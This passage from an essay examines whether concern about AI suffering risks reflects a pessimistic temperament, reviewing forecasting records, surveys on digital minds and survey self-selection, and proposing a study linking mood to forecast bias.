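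The institute suspected that personality played a part, but the traits it mentioned have little to do with pessimism. The sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and spent a median of 80 hours on the project, against 31 for the concerned group, so they may have been more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. A commenter on the earlier tournament had guessed the same, and also predicted that people worried about AI would score higher on neuroticism. These were all guesses, and the institute called for research to test them.

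### Forecasts that have come due

AI has advanced so quickly that many forecasts about it can already be checked. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected more progress than most people, but he forecast that AI would score 32% on one hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

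These results weaken one reason for dismissing people who worry about AI, that they believe the industry's hype. But Todd measured the pace of AI, not the harm it does, and expecting rapid progress doesn't make someone a pessimist or an optimist. A company leader who expects rapid progress to cure diseases would get the same score as a suffering-risk researcher who expects it to create new ways to suffer.

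Some people who expected rapid AI progress overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. They found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario described, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

Dozens of forecasts about AI may also amount to only a few independent ones. Todd says his early forecasts were too low largely because he couldn't tell whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Anyone who judged that trend correctly would have done well on many questions at once, whatever their temperament.

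### Will digital minds be happy?

The expert forecasts closest to suffering risks are about digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience). For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. The median participant thought it as likely as not that digital minds would exist by 2050, and expected that ten years after the first one, their combined capacity for welfare would equal that of a trillion humans. If most of those minds suffered, the total could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

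Caviola and Saad asked whether the welfare of digital minds would on balance be good or bad ten years after the first one was created, assuming that the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). Of the 52 people who answered, 20% expected a negative balance. The median was 5, but the mean was 4.4, and chance could just about explain its difference from neutral.

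Hopeful participants thought developers might design digital minds to enjoy their work, especially if contented systems were more productive. Others thought people would treat digital minds as tools, or that training might itself be painful. Both sets of reasons are easy to understand without knowing anyone's mood.

Most participants had some connection with effective altruism, AI safety or the online forum LessWrong. If those communities mostly attracted pessimists, we would expect a bleaker answer. But a slightly hopeful average doesn't make suffering risks negligible. Caviola and Saad point out that human history could be good for humans on balance and still contain many catastrophes, and the same could be true for digital minds. The 20% is the share of participants who expected a negative balance, not anyone's estimate of how likely one is.

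These forecasts might be impossible to score even after digital minds exist. Participants expected the public to disagree about whether such minds were real, and agreeing on whether they were happy would be even harder.

When outcomes are this far in the future, researchers sometimes check how well people predict one another's opinions. In the existential risk tournament, participants who did this well gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Caviola and Saad found no reliable link between this skill and any belief about digital minds. Four of about 50 correlations looked significant, but none did after a correction for the number of tests. Caviola and Saad add that someone might predict the others' opinions well just by knowing what kind of people were taking part. A person who predicts her colleagues' opinions accurately can also share their mistakes.

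### Who answers the survey?

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contained too many people who already thought digital minds were important. They can't tell whether such people seek out communities that share their interest, whether the communities amplify their views, or whether studying the subject gives people good reasons to worry. The same difficulty applies to the claim that concern about suffering risks comes from a pessimistic temperament.

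Survey organisers have tried to reduce self-selection among AI researchers by revealing little in advance. The invitations for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) didn't mention the content, and 21% of researchers replied. The organisers compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents and ruled out a large bias from the measured demographic differences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also revealed little about its content, and its organisers found no sign of a large bias, though only 15% of those contacted took part. The invitation for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) said only that the survey was about AI, and 6.2% of the researchers invited ended up in the sample. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had less influential publication records, but the organisers saw nothing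 alarming.

To find out what non-respondents thought, the organisers of an earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, picked 28 of them and pressed them by personal email to answer. Only three did. All three expected advanced AI sooner than the average for their group, so there was no sign that the majority who hadn't replied were sceptics, but three people are too few to represent them.

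These checks are reassuring about characteristics such as where people work, but the published comparisons don't cover whether worried or unhappy people are more likely to reply. Hiding the topic should help, because people who don't know a survey is about catastrophe can't volunteer for that reason. But it doesn't change who chose to enter the field years before the invitation.

### Why a good record may not be enough

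Suffering risks are thought to be unlikely, and forecasting records are least informative about unlikely events. Suppose 20 unrelated disasters each have a 2% chance of happening this decade. About two-thirds of the time, none of them will happen, and a forecaster who said 0% every time will have a perfect score, better than that of a forecaster who correctly said 2% every time.

The Brier score also barely separates a person who says 0.1% from one who says 2%. Both get almost 0 if the disaster doesn't happen and almost 1 if it does. Some other scoring rules penalize confident denial much more heavily, but only if the disaster happens.

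Even knowing whether a single suffering risk came about would do little to settle who is biased. If the event that Ana puts at 5% and Ben at 10% never happens, Ana gave that outcome a 95% chance and Ben gave it 90%, so it is only a weak reason to prefer her forecast. If the event did happen, that would be twice as likely on Ben's view, but settling the argument would then be of little use. Some suffering risks also have no date by which they must occur, so the question might never be resolved.

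Skill at forecasting ordinary events may not carry over to extreme ones. A person can learn from experience how often governments fall or prices rise, but nobody has experience of civilisations that settle other planets. The first results from the tournament show no link between the two kinds of judgement, though longer records might. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, and the institute hopes they will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about existential risk.

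Warnings can also make a forecaster's record look worse than it should. If a researcher gives some harm a 30% chance and a government prevents it because of her warning, she will look too pessimistic even if she was right about what would have happened otherwise. She could avoid this by giving one probability for if the government acts and another for if it doesn't, but only one of them can be checked against what happens.

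Forecasting records have no bearing on the moral weight that people give to suffering. If Baumann is right that people disagree about suffering risks more because of their values than their forecasts, most of the disagreement would remain even with perfect records for everyone.

### A test that researchers could run

Researchers could feasibly test whether gloomy people are more concerned about suffering risks and whether they also make the kind of mistake that could produce such concern. Neither question requires scoring forecasts about suffering risks themselves.

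Fewer than fifty people worked on suffering risks in 2022, which is too few for the main part of the test. Even if all of them took part, researchers could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.39 or more between mood and anything else. With 600 participants from outside the field, they could detect one of about 0.11. The invitation should mention forecasting but not suffering or pessimism. Researchers who study suffering risks, and a comparison group who work on preventing extinction, could take the same test as a supplement. The procedure might be:

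1. Measure each participant's mood and dispositional optimism, which is how far they generally expect things to go well. Ask about values too, including what share of people would have to be happy for Caviola and colleagues' imagined world to be worth having. All this should come first, so that thinking about disasters doesn't affect the answers.
2. Ask for the probabilities of 100 events in the coming year, 50 good and 50 bad, on many unrelated subjects. Participants shouldn't be able to influence any of them.
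3. Give everyone the same short case for and against working on suffering risks, and ask how likely such risks are and how much priority they deserve.
4. After a year, compare the forecasts with what happened, separately for good and bad events. Then compare the errors of gloomy and cheerful participants, and of those who were more and less concerned about suffering risks.

Questions about the wider world matter because depressed people's pessimism about their own next month may not extend to it. The good events matter because someone who gives high probabilities to everything will look like a pessimist if the researchers ask only about harms. A simple measure of pessimism is half the difference between a person's average error on bad events and their average error on good ones. Here is how it would work for three imaginary participants, with errors in percentage points:

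| | Error on bad events | Error on good events | Pessimism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expects the worst | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| Gives high probabilities to everything | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Expects the best | −5 | +5 | −5 |

Someone could add mood questions to an existing survey quite cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every few weeks or months. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers to questions about harms, asked in mid-2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The public gave 35%, so ordinary people are not gloomier than specialists about everything. Some of the forecasts can be checked much sooner. For example, the experts' median forecast for losses from cybercrime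 reported to the FBI in 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid.

The next round was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers forecasts of longer lives, greater wealth and fewer deaths from disease. Together the two rounds include both the good and bad outcomes that the test needs. But many of the answers are years away, and since all the questions are about AI, one surprise could affect most of them. The test would also need questions about elections, harvests and epidemics.

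If gloomy participants did turn out to be too pessimistic, we would still need to check whether their bias was large enough to explain their concern. Suppose they put some suffering risk at 10% on average and cheerful participants put it at 4%, a gap of about 1 in log-odds. If the gloomy group's forecasts of ordinary harms were too high by 0.3 in log-odds, the same correction would lower their 10% to about 7.6%. The bias would then explain less than a third of the disagreement, assuming it was no larger for distant events.

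### Arguments without names, and changes of mood

Researchers could test whether mood affects how people judge arguments without waiting to see whether any forecast comes true. They could write pairs of arguments with the same structure and the same flaws but opposite conclusions. In one pair, the first argument might be that catastrophe is fairly likely because it could come about by any of ten independent routes, and the second that a future without disease or poverty is fairly likely for the same reason. Each participant would see only one argument from the pair, without the author's name, and rate how well the reasons supported the conclusion.

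A careful reader of either version should ask whether the routes are really independent. If gloomy participants ask this only about the hopeful version, they are holding other people's conclusions to a standard they don't apply to their own. Cheerful participants might ask it only about the other version. The people who analyse the ratings shouldn't know which participants were gloomy until the analysis is finished.

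The last part of the test would repeat everything after people's moods had changed. As an earlier section suggested, researchers could put the question about happy and unhappy people to patients during treatment for depression. They could add new forecasts and arguments each time, and compare patients who recovered with patients who didn't. The comparison is necessary because people also change their minds in response to events. In the institute's 2023 study, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in eight weeks. Six participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun giving the danger more attention. If those three had also been recovering from depression, researchers could easily have attributed the change to their recovery.

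### Which results would count

The charge that concern about suffering risks comes from pessimism would gain strong support if gloomier people gave higher estimates of those risks, overestimated ordinary harms, underestimated benefits, and judged bleak arguments more leniently than hopeful ones. The support would be stronger if estimates fell among patients who recovered from depression but not among those who stayed depressed. To extend the charge to people who research suffering risks, critics would also need to show that these researchers were gloomier than similar people and made the same errors.

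If mood had no detectable relation to concern in a sample of 600, the charge would be wrong as a general explanation, though mood might still matter for a few people. The charge would also fail if gloomier people were more concerned but no less accurate, and judged both kinds of argument alike. Their mood might then have drawn their attention to the subject without distorting their conclusions.

A third possibility is that mood affects how much moral weight people give to suffering but not their forecasts. Critics could then say that temperament influences the concern, but they would have no evidence of a mistake. To show one, they would need an argument about which mood is better for judging how much suffering matters, and they couldn't get that from forecasting records.

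Good forecasting records would not show that suffering-risk researchers' estimates of these risks are right either. In the earlier model of self-selection, people join the field because they happen to make a large error on one particular question, so they could be perfectly calibrated about everything else.

Before the test begins, both sides should agree on how large a difference would count as evidence of bias. People who dismiss suffering risks should forecast the same events as everyone else. If they expected too few ordinary harms and too many benefits, the size of their error would matter as much as the size of the pessimists' error.
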